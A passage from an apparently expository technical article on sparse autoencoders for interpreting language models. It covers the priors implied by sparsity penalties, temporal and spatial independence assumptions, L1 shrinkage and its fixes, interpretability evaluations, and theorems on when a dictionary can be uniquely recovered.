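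In this one-latent setting, SAE codes computed with L1, L0 or JumpReLU can't be averages under any prior. With Gaussian noise, the average always rises with the observation unless the prior allows only one value, whereas these three methods all give exactly zero over a whole range of observations. Gribonval's result does mean that we can't infer what a researcher believes about the data from the penalty they use. A researcher can use L1 because it is easy to optimize, without assuming that the true codes follow a Laplace distribution.

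*Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2026) also derives an L1 penalty for SAEs from assumptions about the data. It models a document as a mixture of topics, for example 60% sport and 40% finance. The document's embedding, a single vector that represents it, is the sum of many small contributions, each along the direction of one topic. The total strength $s$ follows a Gamma distribution, and the topics' shares $\theta$ follow a Dirichlet distribution. In the simplest case, $s$ follows an exponential distribution with mean $1/\beta$ and every mixture is equally likely. The most probable combination of $s$ and $\theta$ then gives the code $s\theta$ that minimizes squared error plus a multiple of the code's L1 norm.

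So the same loss now rests on a different assumption about the data. If each of $n$ latents has its own Laplace prior with the same $\beta$, the expected total is $n/\beta$, which for an SAE with 24,576 latents is 24,576 times as large as in the topic model. Both assumptions can lead to the same loss because the peak of a probability density depends on the choice of coordinates. The Laplace derivation maximizes the probability density of the code, while the topic-model derivation maximizes the joint density of the total and the mixture.

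Girrbach and Akata give a similar derivation for TopK. They conclude that latents are themes that combine to explain an embedding, and that individual latents may be poorly suited to steering a model. They also built topic models from SAEs, which produced more coherent topics than strong existing methods. This is good evidence that SAEs can find themes in a collection of texts or images. It doesn't show whether the latents are also features the model uses, because the loss would be the same if they only described themes in the data.

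The penalty's formula determines how it ranks codes that reconstruct an activation equally well, whatever prior one has in mind. L1 assigns a lower penalty to the second explanation of "Canada" whether or not anyone believes the codes follow a Laplace distribution. In this sense, we can fairly call the penalty an imposed prior, but checking whether real codes look Laplace would be a poor way to decide whether to trust an L1 SAE.

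### Tokens treated as unrelated

The loss for a whole text is the sum of the losses for its tokens. In the Bayesian reading, a sum of penalties becomes a product of probabilities:

$$p(z_1, \ldots, z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} \exp\left(-\beta S(z_t)\right).$$

A prior that is a product over tokens treats their codes as independent, so the code for one token doesn't change the probability of the next. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Priors in Time* that such a prior also assumes the same degree of sparsity at every position in a text. TopK applies this assumption most literally, because it fixes the same number of active features for every token. BatchTopK lets the number vary but ignores which tokens are neighbors.

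Nearby tokens in a text are not independent. In a passage about Harry Potter, a token that involves wizards makes it likely that the next ones do too. An SAE can still give related tokens related codes, because its encoder treats similar activations similarly. The independence assumption matters more when two explanations fit an activation equally well, because the loss does not favor the one that also worked for the previous token.

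Lubana and colleagues measured how far real activations depart from this assumption in two language models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They first tried to rebuild a token's activation as a weighted sum of the activations before it. With 500 tokens of context, this captured up to 80% of the variance. The weights were fitted using the token's own activation, which makes the task easier than prediction. Even so, 80% is far more than chance, since 500 random directions would capture only about 22% of a random vector in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space.

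They also estimated how many dimensions activations occupy at each position, based on how similar activations from different texts are. The number rose steadily through the text, but stayed almost constant when they shuffled the tokens within each text. They take the rise as a sign that later tokens need more concepts, which conflicts with assuming a fixed level of sparsity. But the estimate measures variation between texts. If every activation contained a single feature, drawn at random from a thousand perpendicular ones, the estimate would be a thousand, even though allowing one feature per token would be enough. The rise could therefore mean that later tokens each contain more features, or only that the texts become more different from each other.

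The paper also includes a proposition about what happens when the budget is too small. If activations lie on a smooth curve or surface, and an SAE reconstructs them well with no more active latents than the local dimension of that curve or surface, then some points very close together must use different latents. Lubana and colleagues call this support switching. For example, a model might arrange the days of the week around a circle. A circle has local dimension one, but a single latent only covers a straight line from the origin, so an SAE with one active latent per input would have to keep switching latents around the circle.

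Such an SAE might have one latent for Monday and another for Tuesday, both correctly labeled, but its codes would not show that Monday is closer to Tuesday than to Thursday. The concept would be scattered over several latents. The proposition is about the size of the budget, so switching to another sparsity rule would not help if it allowed the same number of latents.

As an alternative, Lubana and colleagues built Temporal Feature Analysis. It splits each activation into a part that it can predict from the context and a new part, and requires sparsity only of the new part. They trained it on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B, along with three standard SAEs. On web text, it explained 79% of the variance, against 69% for the ReLU SAE, 78% for TopK and 79% for BatchTopK. They then separated the activations for each story into a slowly changing part and a quickly changing part, and measured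 how similar each was to the codes, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Code | Slow part | Fast part |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| TopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Temporal Feature Analysis, predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Temporal Feature Analysis, new part | 0.19 | 0.75 |

The three SAEs are almost identical here, so the choice between these sparsity rules has little to do with whatever the SAEs miss about slow changes.

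In 50 synthetic stories, the predictable codes were much more alike within an event than across events, while the SAE codes showed little similarity in either case. The predictable codes also did better on sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. Grouping the words by their SAE codes suggested that "man" was a noun, while grouping them by their predictable codes gave the correct reading.

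These comparisons somewhat favor the new method by design, because its predictable part is a weighted average over earlier tokens, which makes it smooth, and can use any number of latents. An experiment on the model's behavior is more convincing. Lubana and colleagues placed nine words on a three-by-three grid and gave Gemma-2-2B a random walk of 500 tokens between neighboring words, from which it learned to predict the next word. They replaced the last token's representation with that of another word on the grid. With the predictable codes, the model's predictions changed as expected for four of the nine words, but standard SAE codes did not allow this.

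None of this shows that an individual SAE latent has the wrong label. The new part of the code contained latents for things like optimism, universities and slang, much like those in standard SAEs. The misread sentences come closest to an error, but the problem there is how whole codes group together. The alternative has assumptions too, since it treats the new parts of different tokens as independent. In a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the predictable part did not come to dominate as it had in middle layers, and Lubana and colleagues suggest that standard SAEs may make the right assumptions for late layers.

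### Patches treated as unrelated

In October 2026, Mencattini and colleagues applied the same argument to images. For a vision model, an SAE's loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each image patch. Shuffling the patches along with their codes does not change the loss, so the loss does not favor a latent that covers a whole object over one that covers scattered pieces. This conclusion depends only on the loss being a sum, so Gribonval's objection does not affect it.

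Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, gives each patch two codes. Training pushes the first, a smooth code, to resemble those of neighboring patches, while the second captures local detail such as edges. They first tested it on synthetic images with known concepts, on a 16 by 16 grid of patches. They did not generate the images from their own prior, because that would have given their method an unfair advantage. For each of four sparsity rules, they compared the spatial and standard versions in 300 matched runs. The table shows how often the spatial version did better.

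| Measure | ReLU | JumpReLU | TopK | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with true concepts | 85.7% | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Less mixing of concepts | 87.7% | 96.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Active on the right patches | 85.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reconstruction | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The wins on mixing mean that latents in the standard SAEs more often mixed several true concepts, which is evidence of wrong concepts as well as scattered ones. The table counts these wins but doesn't show how large they were. Spatial-SAE also changes the encoder, which can use information from neighboring patches. To isolate the effect of the spatial penalty, Mencattini and colleagues compared the same design with and without it. In every setting, the penalty raised the F1 score, which measures how well latents are active on the right patches, by up to 6.9 percentage points.

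The sparsity rule matters more here than it did for slow and fast changes in language. With three of the rules, concepts improved but reconstruction got worse, while with JumpReLU both improved. The independence assumption may not be the only cause of the mixing. Mencattini and colleagues note that at a fixed level of sparsity, the dictionary with the best reconstruction can have latents that mix concepts.

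They then trained both kinds of SAE on activations from DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, using photographs in which people had labeled every region. For each label, such as "grass", they found the latent that detected it best and compared its F1 with that of a simple classifier trained on the labels. With TopK, the average rose from 57.5% of the classifier's score for standard SAEs to 65.4% for spatial ones. A measure of how consistent codes are within a region rose from 15.5 to 25.9. A language model that was not told which method had produced each latent also rated the spatial ones higher under all four rules. The spatial SAEs explained less variance, mostly in fine detail, where they trailed the standard SAEs by 0.37, compared with 0.11 for content that changes slowly across an image.

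In the example images, the standard latents for grass, ceilings and staircases have holes inside the regions they should cover. This looks like scattering, since the latents still respond to the right concepts. The holes would also mislead someone who assumed that a patch contains no grass if the grass latent is inactive there. But the labels record how people divide up a scene, and DINOv2 may divide it differently. If it represents long and short grass separately, a latent with holes could be closer to the model's own feature than one that covers the whole lawn.

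## How the L1 penalty shrinks activations

The L1 penalty makes active latents weaker than they should be. If the directions in a dictionary are perpendicular, we can calculate exactly how much weaker and show that the shrinkage doesn't change which latents are active. The analysis is more complicated when directions overlap, or when the same setting controls both the shrinkage and the number of active latents.

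### Soft and hard thresholding

Take a single direction of length one, and let $a$ be how far an activation extends along it. With an L1 penalty, the best strength $z$ for the latent minimizes

$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda |z|.$$

Suppose $a$ is positive. As $z$ rises from zero, the squared error falls at a rate of $2(a - z)$, while the penalty rises at a rate of $\lambda$. The two rates balance at $z = a - \lambda/2$. If $a$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$, raising $z$ never pays, so it stays at zero:

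$$z = \max(a - \lambda/2,\; 0).$$

Statisticians call this soft thresholding. Each increase in strength adds the same amount to the penalty per unit, but the reconstruction hardly improves as the strength nears $a$, so the latent always stops short of $a$. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of a latent that should have strength 1. With $\lambda = 1$, it gets strength 1/2, although strength 1 would give a perfect reconstruction.

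With L0, the latent pays a fixed price for being active, so we minimize

$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda\,[z \neq 0],$$

where the bracket is 1 if $z$ is not zero and 0 otherwise. Only two values of $z$ make sense. Setting $z = 0$ costs $a^2$, and setting $z = a$ costs $\lambda$. The latent therefore keeps its full strength if $a^2$ exceeds $\lambda$ and drops to zero otherwise, which is hard thresholding.

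Suppose the activation for "Canada" contains three perpendicular features: "country" at strength 5, "North America" at 1 and "noun" at 0.3. The squared error is then a sum of one term per direction, so we can apply each rule to one latent at a time. L1 with $\lambda = 0.8$ subtracts 0.4 from each strength, stopping at 0, which leaves 4.6, 0.6 and 0. L0 with $\lambda = 0.16$ keeps every strength above 0.4 unchanged, which leaves 5, 1 and 0. Both select the same latents, and only the strengths differ. Whenever the directions are perpendicular, an L1 penalty with weight $\lambda$ selects the same latents as an L0 penalty with weight $\lambda^2/4$.

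Someone who labels latents by reading the inputs that activate them would choose the same labels in both cases, but could misjudge how much each concept matters. "North America" has lost 40% of its strength and "country" only 8%, so "country" now looks nearly eight times as strong as "North America" instead of five times.

If directions overlap, L1 can select the wrong latents, as it did with the blended direction for "Canada". Even when directions are perpendicular, L1 can select different latents from L0, because $\lambda$ sets both the shrinkage and the number of active latents. In the example, L0 leaves a squared error of 0.09, all of it from dropping "noun". For L1 to get the error that low, $\lambda$ has to fall to about 0.35, which keeps "noun" active at 0.13. L1 therefore uses three latents to match the reconstruction error that L0 reaches with two.

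### How statisticians dealt with the bias

Statisticians knew about this bias long before anyone applied SAEs to language models. In 1996, Robert Tibshirani introduced the Lasso ("least absolute shrinkage and selection operator"), a regression method that predicts an outcome from many variables and puts an L1 penalty on their coefficients. Finding a code with a fixed dictionary is the same kind of problem, with the directions as variables and the activation as the outcome. Tibshirani wanted some shrinkage because smaller coefficients vary less from one noisy sample to the next, so a little bias can improve predictions. But Meinshausen and Bühlmann showed in 2006 that the $\lambda$ that gives the best predictions tends to keep irrelevant variables, much as "noun" stayed active above.

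In 2001, Fan and Li proposed a different penalty called SCAD (smoothly clipped absolute deviation). It rises like L1 for small values and then levels off, so large coefficients don't shrink at all. Its guarantees assume that the true nonzero coefficients are large enough to fall where the penalty is flat. With SCAD, the objective can also have several local minima, so the result may depend on where the search starts.

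The adaptive Lasso, which Zou introduced in 2006, keeps L1 but divides each coefficient's $\lambda$ by a rough first estimate of its size, so coefficients with large estimates shrink less. This requires a reasonably good first estimate, which is hard to get for an SAE. Its dictionary has more directions than the activation has dimensions, so ordinary least squares doesn't give a unique estimate.

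Refitting uses the Lasso only to select variables, then fits their coefficients again without a penalty. It depends on good selection because it can't restore a variable that the Lasso dropped, and it removes the shrinkage from any variable that the Lasso kept by mistake.

The table shows the results of these repairs on the "Canada" example, with $\lambda = 0.8$ for all the L1-based methods. For SCAD, the parameter that sets where the penalty levels off has its usual value of 3.7. The adaptive Lasso uses the true strengths as its first estimate.

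| Method | "country" | "North America" | "noun" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True strength | 5 | 1 | 0.3 |
| L1 | 4.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| SCAD | 5 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Adaptive Lasso | 4.92 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Refitting after L1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| L0 with $\lambda = 0.16$ | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The classic guarantees for SCAD and the adaptive Lasso also assume that data about the same coefficients keep accumulating, but an SAE must produce each code from a single activation.

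### Feature suppression in language models

In February 2024, Wright and Sharkey described the same bias in SAEs and called it feature suppression. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* derives soft thresholding for a loss that averages the squared error over the $d$ dimensions of the activation. With an L1 weight of $c$, each latent shrinks by $cd/2$. They trained SAEs on the six layers of Pythia-70m, a small language model with 512 dimensions, using $c = 0.002$. By the formula, each latent shrinks by about 0.51, and a feature weaker than that would disappear.

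In the first five layers, the reconstructions were 11% to 16% shorter than the original activations. In the sixth, the difference was less than 1%.

To correct the shrinkage, they froze the encoder, so that the same latents stayed active on the same inputs, and retrained the decoder along with a scaling factor for each latent, without a sparsity penalty. This lowered the reconstruction error by about 9%. Replacing the model's activations with reconstructions makes its predictions worse, and the retraining removed 24% of that damage, as measured by perplexity. When they trained only the scaling factors and the decoder's offset, the error fell by 6% and the damage by 16%.

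The decoder directions hardly moved during the repair, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 between old and new. This suggests the L1 penalty had mainly affected activation strengths. But the comparison is a weak test of what L1 does to directions, because training started from the L1 solution and the encoder couldn't change.

The simple formula was also only partly right. It predicts that every latent loses the same amount, regardless of how strong it is or how often it is active. The amount that training added back had almost no correlation with a latent's strength (−0.08), but the correlation rose to 0.38 after controlling for frequency. The amount added back also had a correlation of 0.57 with frequency, where the formula predicts none. Real latents are not perpendicular and interfere with each other, so the one-latent calculation is at best an approximation.

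### Separating detection from strength

*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) tried to prevent shrinkage during training instead of repairing it afterwards. An SAE's encoder has to detect whether a latent should be active and estimate how strong it should be, but only detection needs a sparsity penalty. A Gated SAE therefore computes two numbers for each latent. If the first number (the gate) is above zero, the latent switches on, and the second number sets its strength.

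The two numbers share an encoder direction but have their own offsets and can differ in scale. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate. An extra loss term trains the gates to detect features by penalizing poor reconstruction from the gate values alone. This term uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the shrunken gate values don't influence the dictionary.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues also used a better measure of shrinkage. Comparing lengths, as Wright and Sharkey did, overstates the problem, because a reconstruction that leaves something out is shorter even if no latent is too weak. Their measure is

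$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{x} \cdot x]}.$$

$\gamma$ is the number by which all reconstructions should be divided to minimize squared error, so it is 1 without shrinkage and below 1 with it. In the "Canada" example, $\gamma$ is 0.91 for L1 and exactly 1 for L0, although L0 drops "noun". On a one-layer language model and on Pythia-2.8B, $\gamma$ was close to 1 for Gated SAEs but below 1 for standard L1 SAEs, where it fell further as $\lambda$ increased. Gated SAEs also needed about half as many active latents for similar reconstruction quality.

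To test how much of the Gated SAEs' advantage came from correcting shrinkage, Rajamanoharan and colleagues took standard SAEs for the one-layer model, froze their encoder and decoder directions, and trained only a new scale and offset for each latent's strength. This removed the shrinkage but produced only a small part of the advantage. The rest had to come from different encoder or decoder directions, so the L1 penalty had affected more than strengths.

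To compare the dictionaries on their own, they discarded the encoders and used a search algorithm to find codes for each dictionary. Gated dictionaries were slightly better at most levels of sparsity. However, the best standard dictionary, from an SAE with an L0 of about 99, was about as good as the best Gated one, from an SAE with an L0 of about 20. Standard SAEs trained with a stronger penalty often had worse dictionaries. Much of the remaining advantage therefore probably comes from the encoder, which determines when each latent is active. Two dictionaries that reconstruct equally well can still contain different directions, so this comparison can't establish that both found the same concepts.

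Gao and colleagues reached a similar result with TopK. For each input, they refitted the strengths of the active latents to minimize reconstruction error, without changing which latents were active. The strengths rose on average in ReLU SAEs, as we would expect after L1 shrinkage, but not in TopK SAEs, where the changes were also smaller. Refitting closed only part of the reconstruction gap between ReLU and TopK SAEs.

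JumpReLU followed in July 2024. Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain why a threshold helps by considering a latent whose value before the ReLU is often slightly positive even when the feature is absent. An ordinary ReLU lets these false positives through. Lowering the encoder's offset removes them, but it also weakens every correct activation by the same amount. A threshold removes the false positives without changing the stronger values.

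Both rules are standard in work from 2026. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used JumpReLU with an L0 penalty for a large set of SAEs trained on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They cite its slightly better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and note that it lets the number of active latents vary between tokens. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) uses SAEs to study how language models reason, and it uses TopK to avoid shrinkage. ReLU with L1 still appears in comparisons, usually as the baseline.

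TopK can still produce incorrect strengths. If two directions overlap and TopK drops one, the remaining latent can become too strong because it takes on part of the other's strength.

### Whether latents became easier to interpret

Rajamanoharan, the paper's other authors and their colleagues rated 342 latents from Gated and standard SAEs without knowing which type each was. They judged whether each latent was interpretable, scoring "no" as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26), and the test for an improvement fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). Removing shrinkage may have helped a little, but the study was too small to tell. It gives no sign that the L1 latents were mostly meaningless.

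The later JumpReLU paper collected 405 human ratings and found that Gated, TopK and JumpReLU latents were about equally interpretable. An automated test of 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs found small differences between the types and much larger variation within each type. Neither comparison included a standard L1 SAE, so neither measures how removing shrinkage affects interpretability.

That study did find that TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had more latents active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs, which still apply L1 to their gates. Such latents tend to be harder to interpret. This fits the suspicion at Anthropic that L1's pressure on strong activations has some benefit, but the effect was small. Even in the worst case, these latents made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or fewer than 80 out of 131,000.

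*CE-Bench* (2025) compared 36 SAEs of six types, including standard L1 SAEs, all trained on Gemma-2-2B. TopK SAEs and p-annealing SAEs, whose penalty starts as L1 and gradually moves towards L0, consistently had the highest interpretability scores. Shrinkage can't fully explain this ranking, because Gated, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs also avoid shrinkage but scored lower.

Such scores may also miss real differences. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) note that automated interpretability tests often distinguish poorly between SAE types. Across more than 200 SAEs, they found that better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably lead to better results on practical tasks.

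A latent can also be easy to label but have little effect when researchers add its direction to a model's activations to steer the output. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared interpretability with steering performance in 90 SAEs and found a rank correlation of only about 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was similar for ReLU SAEs with L1 (0.36) and for TopK SAEs (0.39), which avoid shrinkage, so avoiding it did not make interpretability a noticeably better guide to steering.

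The clearest change was in which inputs activate a latent. Gao and colleagues used a simple automated method to describe latents in GPT-2 SAEs as patterns of tokens, then checked how well each pattern predicted where its latent was active. At a similar L0, the patterns captured over 1.5 times as large a share of activations for TopK latents as for ReLU latents, with only slightly more false predictions. They take this as evidence that ReLU latents have more spurious activations, as we would expect if a ReLU can't remove weak false positives without also weakening the correct activations.

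## What mathematics guarantees about recovering the true features

Under some conditions, the choice of penalty makes no difference. If an activation is the sum of a few directions in a dictionary, and those directions differ enough from each other, the code with the lowest L1 norm is also the code with the fewest active latents. Mathematicians have found several such conditions for a dictionary known in advance. An SAE also has to learn its dictionary, and the guarantees for that harder problem require much stronger assumptions about the data.

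### When the dictionary is known

The simplest condition uses the dictionary's coherence $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine similarity between two of its directions. In 2003, David Donoho and Michael Elad proved a guarantee for any activation that has an exact code with $k$ active latents, where

$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

No other code with $k$ or fewer active latents can rebuild that activation, and the code with the lowest L1 is the same one.

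The proof is short. Suppose two codes rebuild the same activation, and let $h$ be the difference between them. Then $Wh = 0$, so the directions in $h$ cancel out. The entry $h_i$ has to be balanced by the other entries, and each of those reaches at most a share $\mu$ of its own size along direction $i$:

$$|h_i| \le \mu \sum_{j \ne i} |h_j|, \qquad\text{so}\qquad |h_i| \le \frac{\mu}{1+\mu} \sum_j |h_j|.$$

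Each latent accounts for at most $\mu/(1+\mu)$ of the total change, so the $k$ active latents of the first code account for at most $k\mu/(1+\mu)$, which is less than half when $k$ is below the bound. More than half of the change therefore falls on latents that were at zero, where any change raises L1. Changes to the active latents can't lower L1 enough to offset this, so the second code must have a higher L1. The second code must also have more than $k$ active latents. Otherwise its active latents would account for less than half of the change too, and some of the change would have to fall on latents that are zero in both codes, which is impossible.

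The dictionary that allows two explanations of "Canada" has a coherence of 0.7, because of the blended direction $d$. This makes the bound 1.2, so the guarantee covers only codes with a single active latent. It doesn't cover the first explanation, which uses two.

Coherence depends only on the closest pair of directions, wherever in the dictionary they are. The irrepresentable condition, which comes from the study of the Lasso, instead asks about the latents that should be active for a given input. Put their directions in a matrix $W_A$, and suppose that all their strengths are positive. Every inactive direction $w_j$ must then satisfy

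$$w_j^{\top} W_A \left(W_A^{\top} W_A\right)^{-1} \mathbf{1} < 1,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. If the active directions are perpendicular, the left side is just the sum of the inactive direction's cosine similarities with them.

For "Canada", the active directions should be $e_1$ and $e_2$. The condition fails because $d$ has a similarity of 0.7 with each, which sums to 1.4. An L1 penalty leaves $\lambda/2$ of each feature's strength unexplained, and along $d$ these unexplained parts add up to $1.4 \times \lambda/2$. A latent switches on when it can explain more than $\lambda/2$, so $d$ switches on however small $\lambda$ is. It then replaces $e_1$ and $e_2$ completely, because each unit of $d$ substitutes for 1.4 units of the other two combined and needs only 0.2 units of corrections.

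Minimizing L0 still gives a unique code here. Any four of the five directions are linearly independent, so no second exact code with two active latents can exist. Minimizing L1 does not find this sparsest code.

A third condition, the restricted isometry property, concerns groups of directions rather than pairs. It requires that for every code $z$ with at most $s$ active latents,

$$(1-\delta)\,\|z\|_2^2 \;\le\; \|Wz\|_2^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\,\|z\|_2^2.$$

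In other words, sparse codes keep roughly the same length when the decoder turns them into activations. If this holds for $s = 2k$ with any $\delta$ below 1, two different codes with $k$ active latents can't produce the same activation, because their difference has at most $2k$ nonzero entries and the decoder can't map it to zero. Emmanuel Candès showed in 2008 that L1 minimization also finds the right code if $\delta$ is below about 0.41. In the "Canada" dictionary, $\delta$ is 0.995 for groups of four, which is just low enough to guarantee uniqueness but far too high for Candès's L1 guarantee.

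Restricted isometry allows many more active latents than coherence does. *Dictionary Learning for the Almost-Linear Sparsity Regime* (Novikov and White, 2022) puts the classic limit at around $\sqrt{n}$ active latents in $n$ dimensions. With restricted isometry, the number can grow almost in proportion to $n$. Large sets of random directions very probably have this property, but it is hard to check for a particular dictionary. With 4,096 directions and 40 active latents, there are about $10^{170}$ groups of 80 directions to test.

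### The guarantees at a realistic size

An SAE for Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activations might have 32 times as many latents. That makes 73,728 directions, which can't all be far apart. The Welch bound gives the lowest coherence that any $m$ directions in $n$ dimensions can have:

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{m-n}{n(m-1)}}.$$

Here it is 0.0205, so the coherence guarantee covers at most 24 active latents. The table adds two sizes from recent papers. The smaller is from *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, and the larger is the size of the biggest SAE that Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained for *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*.

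| Directions | Dimensions | Lowest possible coherence | Active latents covered | Active latents used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 768 | 0.0325 | 15 | 40 |
| 73,728 | 2,304 | 0.0205 | 24 | often 80 or more |
| 131,072 | 3,072 | 0.0178 | 28 | 128 |

These figures are upper limits, because they assume the best possible arrangement of directions. If we drew the 73,728 directions at random, the closest pair would have a similarity of about 0.13, and the guarantee would cover only four active latents.

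But these are worst-case bounds, and recovery can succeed even when they aren't met. They allow for an inactive direction that is similar to every active one at once. A random direction has a similarity of about 1/48 with each active direction, but about half of these similarities are negative, so they mostly cancel. With 80 active latents, the sum in the irrepresentable condition would typically have a magnitude of about 0.19. Even the largest sum for any inactive direction would be around 0.8, still below 1. By this rough estimate, L1 would usually find the right latents with up to about 100 active.

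Unlike random dictionaries, real ones can contain clusters of latents for related concepts. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the latents near the one for the Golden Gate Bridge include latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two other places in San Francisco. Similarities within such a cluster add up, much as they did for $d$, instead of cancelling. L1 is therefore most likely to choose the wrong latents among closely related concepts, where a wrong label is also hardest to notice.

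### When the dictionary has to come from the data

If both the dictionary and the codes are unknown, we can't recover the order or scale of the directions, because we can reorder or rescale them and adjust the codes to match without changing any reconstruction. Enough data can determine the rest of the dictionary and the codes.

Suppose "country" and "North America" are the only features active on some inputs, at varying strengths. Those inputs all lie in one plane, and inputs with only "country" and "Europe" active lie in another. The two planes meet in a single line, which is the direction for "country". Another dictionary with two active latents per input has to reproduce both planes, so it has to contain the line where they meet. Most of the uniqueness theorems use some version of this argument. It requires the strengths to vary, because otherwise the inputs would not fill out the planes,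 and it requires "country" to occur with different features.

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein published an early theorem of this kind in 2006. They assumed that every input has exactly $k$ active features, that each possible combination of $k$ features occurs on at least $k+1$ inputs, and that these inputs are not aligned by coincidence. They also placed conditions on any rival dictionary and its codes. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) removed the conditions on the rival. Its theorem requires the true dictionary to map any two different codes with $k$ active features to different activations. Under this condition, and given enough suitable data, any method that rebuilds the data exactly with at most $k$ active latents per input recovers the original dictionary and codes.

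This is about as strong an answer to the title question as one could hope for, because the method's sparsity rule does not matter as long as the method succeeds. But an L1 solution with three active latents where two would be enough, as for "Canada", does not meet the requirement. The result also requires far more data than anyone could collect. With 4,096 features and 40 active at a time, $k+1$ inputs for every combination of 40 features comes to about $10^{98}$ inputs.

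Far fewer inputs are needed to guarantee a unique solution if features activate at random. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) assumes that each feature is active independently of the others, with strengths symmetric around zero. The number of inputs needed then grows only as $n \log n$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions. For 2,304 dimensions, that is about 18,000 times an unknown constant. To prove this, the researchers analyzed one feature across all inputs instead of one input across all features. Each feature is active on a small share of inputs, and any mixture of two or more features is active on clearly more, so the sparsest patterns are the individual features.

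The theorem only covers dictionaries with exactly as many directions as dimensions, which rules out superposition. But it shows another gap between L0 and L1. The dictionary with the sparsest patterns is unique even when a fixed share of all features is active on each input. Spielman and colleagues also designed an efficient algorithm that minimizes L1 instead of L0, but they could prove it works only for up to about $\sqrt{n}$ active features, or 48 in 2,304 dimensions, ignoring constants. They also proved that algorithms of this style fail with high probability when the number of active features is somewhat higher, even though the data still determine the correct dictionary.

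Novikov and White give an algorithm for dictionaries with more directions than dimensions. It finds the subspace for each input's active features and then intersects the subspaces. It works when the number of active features per input is as large as the number of dimensions, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm assumes that every combination of features is equally likely, which is far from true in language, where "country" and "North America" occur together much more often than "country" and "semicolon". In the hardest case, it also needs on the order of $n^4$ inputs, or about $3 \times 10^{13}$ here.

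### Why some assumption is unavoidable

All of these theorems assume that the true codes are sparse and that activations are linear combinations of features. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) gives a well-known negative result for the case without such assumptions. It studies methods that try to separate the underlying factors in images, such as an object's shape and position, without labels.

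If the factors $z$ are independent and continuous, there are provably infinitely many invertible functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, although almost everywhere each entry of $f(z)$ depends on every entry of $z$. A generator that turns $z$ into images can be rewritten to start from $f(z)$ and still produce the same images with the same probabilities. No method that uses only the images can determine whether the factors were $z$ or $f(z)$.

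This theorem doesn't apply to SAEs, for two reasons. Its scrambling function $f$ can be highly nonlinear, whereas an SAE's decoder is linear. It also needs factors with a smooth probability density, whereas the entries of a sparse code are exactly zero most of the time, and scrambling usually destroys those zeros. Locatello and colleagues note that their result doesn't make the task hopeless in practice. It shows that a method needs the right assumptions about both the data and the model. A sparsity penalty supplies the assumption about the model, but whether a language model's features are sparse depends on the data, not on the penalty.

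They also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The random seed and the settings, such as the strength of the penalty, seemed to matter more than the method, and they could not pick out the good models without labels. These models were not SAEs, but anyone comparing two sparsity penalties must also separate the penalty's effect from the seed's.

### Whether another dictionary could do as well

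Peng and colleagues ask whether dictionaries of other sizes, with other numbers of active latents, could explain the same activations. They assume a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation is exactly a sum of at most $k$ true features with non-negative strengths, and the feature directions satisfy the lower bound of the restricted isometry property for groups of $2k$. They also assume that every combination of $k$ features occurs, with strengths that vary freely.

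Under these premises, they prove three things about any other dictionary that rebuilds every activation exactly and satisfies the same isometry condition:

- It can't get by with fewer than $k$ active latents.
- If it has the same size and the same $k$, it is the true dictionary.
- If it is smaller, it needs at least $2k$ active latents on some inputs.

The first part explains why three latents could reach an L0 of one in the two-dimensional example. Each of the three points had its own direction, which worked only because the features' strengths never changed. When the strengths of two features vary independently, their combinations fill a region of the plane, which no finite set of lines can cover.

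However, the theorem does not rule out a larger dictionary that uses $k$ latents or more. The "Canada" dictionary, for example, contains four perpendicular directions plus the blend $d$. Even if the four are the true features and can rebuild everything on their own, using $d$ gives a lower L1 penalty. Since nobody knows how many features a language model has, an SAE may well have room for extra directions like $d$.

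The premise about combinations is also hard to accept literally. With 131,072 features and 128 active at a time, there are about $10^{439}$ combinations, and some can never occur because, for example, no token starts with both C and D.

The second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, is closer to what SAEs do. It covers dictionaries that are too small to hold all the features and only rebuild activations approximately. The premises are:

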